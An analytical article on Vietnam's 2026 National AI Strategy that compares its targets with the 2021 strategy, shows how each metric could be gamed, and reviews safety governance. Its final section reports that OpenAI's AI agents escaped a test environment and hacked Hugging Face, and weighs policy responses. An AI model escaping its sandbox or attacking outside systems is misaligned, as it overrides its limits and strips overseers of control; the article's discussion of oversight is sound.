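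The new strategy requires more than the old one. Kim Loan (2026), in *Gov't approves National AI Strategy*, describes a shift from adding AI to existing services to designing services around it. Heads of ministries and provinces must answer to the government for their results. The state is to pay for the strategy's tasks through orders, assignments and bidding, with additional private and international money. Officials are also to study tax breaks and help with interest payments.

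Dung changed jobs twice during this process. He was in Thai Nguyen in March 2025 and may still have been there in May. By September he was either in the province or on the Central Steering Committee, and he was deputy culture minister when the strategy came out. No known document credits him with any part in drafting the amendment or the new strategy. The Central Steering Committee or the government committee he joined in June 2026 may have discussed a draft, but that wouldn't show what he contributed.

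### The targets of 2021 and 2026

The table compares the two strategies' targets for 2030, except where it gives another date.

| Subject | 2021 strategy | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Top 4 in ASEAN and top 50 in the world for AI research, development and application | Top 3 in Southeast Asia for AI research and development; top 10 in Asia by 2045 |
| Share of GDP | None | About 6% from the "AI economy" |
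| Exports | None | About US$5 billion |
| Labour productivity | Improvement, no number | Up 10–15% in sectors that apply AI |
| Use by firms | No number | About 60% apply AI to improve efficiency |
| Use by officials | Wide use in public administration by 2025, no number | All use AI at work every week |
| AI brands | 10 with a regional reputation | At least 10 able to compete regionally and internationally |
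| Skills | Basic skills for "direct workers", plus experts and engineers; no numbers | Experts, retraining and skills for all; official summaries give no numbers |

The full decision may still include the four figures from the August draft. The 2026 target for regional rank is one place higher than the old target, but it doesn't cover the application of AI. The official summaries include no world rank for 2030.

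### Where a target could mislead

Like the 2021 Decision, the official summaries of the new strategy do not specify an index for measuring Vietnam's rank. If the ministry counted papers, Vietnam could rise by publishing more weak ones, as UNESCO warned. Citations per paper would be a better measure. The number of Vietnamese methods that foreign developers adopt would be better still, though harder to collect.

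The target for AI's share of GDP means little until the government publishes a definition of the AI economy. Suppose a bank adds $1 billion of value in a year and AI accounts for $20 million of it. Counting the whole bank would add 50 times as much to the AI economy as counting only AI's contribution, with no change in what the bank can do.

**Exports.** Customs records and company accounts could supply the figure, but it again depends on which products count. VietNamNet's account of the draft refers to exports of "AI-integrated" products, while the final announcement refers to AI products. If a phone with AI features counts, a factory could reach $5 billion by assembling ten million phones at $500 each. If $450 of each phone's price paid for imported parts, only $500 million would be value added in Vietnam, and the AI might be entirely foreign. Counting only the value that Vietnamese companies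 add through AI would be more informative.

**Use by firms.** The draft, as VietNamNet describes it, aims for about 60% of the businesses that adopt AI to record higher productivity, lower costs or more revenue. The announced target is for about 60% of all enterprises to apply AI to improve efficiency. In a country with 100 firms, if ten adopted AI and six of them did better, the country would meet the draft's target but fall far short of the announced one. If 60 adopted AI and none did better, it would miss the draft's target but arguably meet the announced one, since those firms were trying to improve efficiency.

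The draft's version was the better test of results, but it also needed an adoption target. In Viet Nam News' *AI and Việt Nam’s growth challenge* (2026), Nguyen Dinh Truc, director of the Institute of Vietnam and World Economy, argues that using AI to draft documents or presentations does not necessarily make a company more productive once it has paid for the tools. He thinks AI adds value only when a firm builds it into its processes and has reliable data, clear accountability and staff who can judge the output. The same article cites an estimate by Professor Tran Tho Dat's team that AI could add 0.72 to 2.05 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. This is a model forecast, and its range is wide because much depends on how well firms and the state use AI.

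Software logs could record which officials opened an AI assistant each week, but not whether it helped them. An official could meet a weekly-use target by asking one trivial question. VNA's *Vietnam targets top-three ASEAN ranking in AI by 2030* (2026) reports a target for data and AI to support 60% of administrative decisions. That target could also be met without improving decisions, because "support" might mean an automatic summary that nobody reads. VNA also reports a goal of raising satisfaction with AI-supported public services by at least 30%. This is closer to what citizens care about, although satisfaction could also rise because an office hired more staff. Comparing waiting times and error rates in similar offices with and without AI would be a stronger test.

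Certificates are the easiest measure of AI skills to count, but universities could reach a target for AI degrees partly by renaming computing courses, and ten million people could take a short online lesson without learning to spot a wrong answer. Testing users on tasks from their own jobs a few months after the course would be a better measure of what they learned. For engineers, employers' experience of new graduates would be a useful check.

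Some of these problems may be solved later, as the strategy includes plans for regularly reviewed indicators of AI transformation at ministry, sector, local and national level. But officials who are accountable for results have a reason to prefer definitions that make those results look better, so someone outside the reporting ministries should check the figures.

### Safety and the call to slow down

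Safe and trustworthy AI governance is the last of the strategy's nine pillars. In the draft that Tu presented, it covered ethics, security, legal compliance, and the testing and monitoring of AI systems. The official summaries give no numerical target for safety, such as a share of systems tested. A ministry could therefore meet the published targets while doing only what the law requires on safety. However, the science ministry launched a national database of AI systems on the day it announced the strategy, to help with monitoring and inspection. The database's value will depend on how fully companies and agencies declare the systems they use.

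A month later reporters asked the ministry about calls abroad to slow AI development. Viet Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026) gives the background. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for models to be improved more slowly, without halting training, so that companies had time to make them safe. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed that Europe work with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom to test models and give early warning of danger. OpenAI announced more independent evaluation on 22 September.

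The ministry's research body, the National Institute for Digital Technologies and Digital Transformation, wrote the reply of 30 September. The institute accepted that advanced AI brings significant new risks but argued that one incident doesn't prove AI in general has escaped human control. It thought the foreign proposals all amounted to using AI's benefits while strengthening safety, and said Vietnam was already doing this through its AI law and national ethics framework. Under the law, people must keep the power to oversee AI systems and intervene in their actions. Developers, providers and users remain legally responsible however autonomous a system becomes.

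The institute was right that none of the three had proposed stopping AI, but its summary blurs the difference between Amodei's request for a slower pace and Vietnam's strategy, which is designed to speed up adoption. Legal liability is only a partial answer to the July incident. It gives companies a reason to be careful and settles who pays for damage, but it doesn't keep an agent inside its test environment. A legal power to intervene is of little use if nobody notices the escape in time.

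Vietnam has little frontier development to slow down. Much of its exposure comes from foreign models, including the one Viettel adapted, and Vietnamese courts may find it hard to hold foreign developers accountable. Joining a testing and early-warning arrangement like von der Leyen's would probably protect the country more than slowing its own developers.
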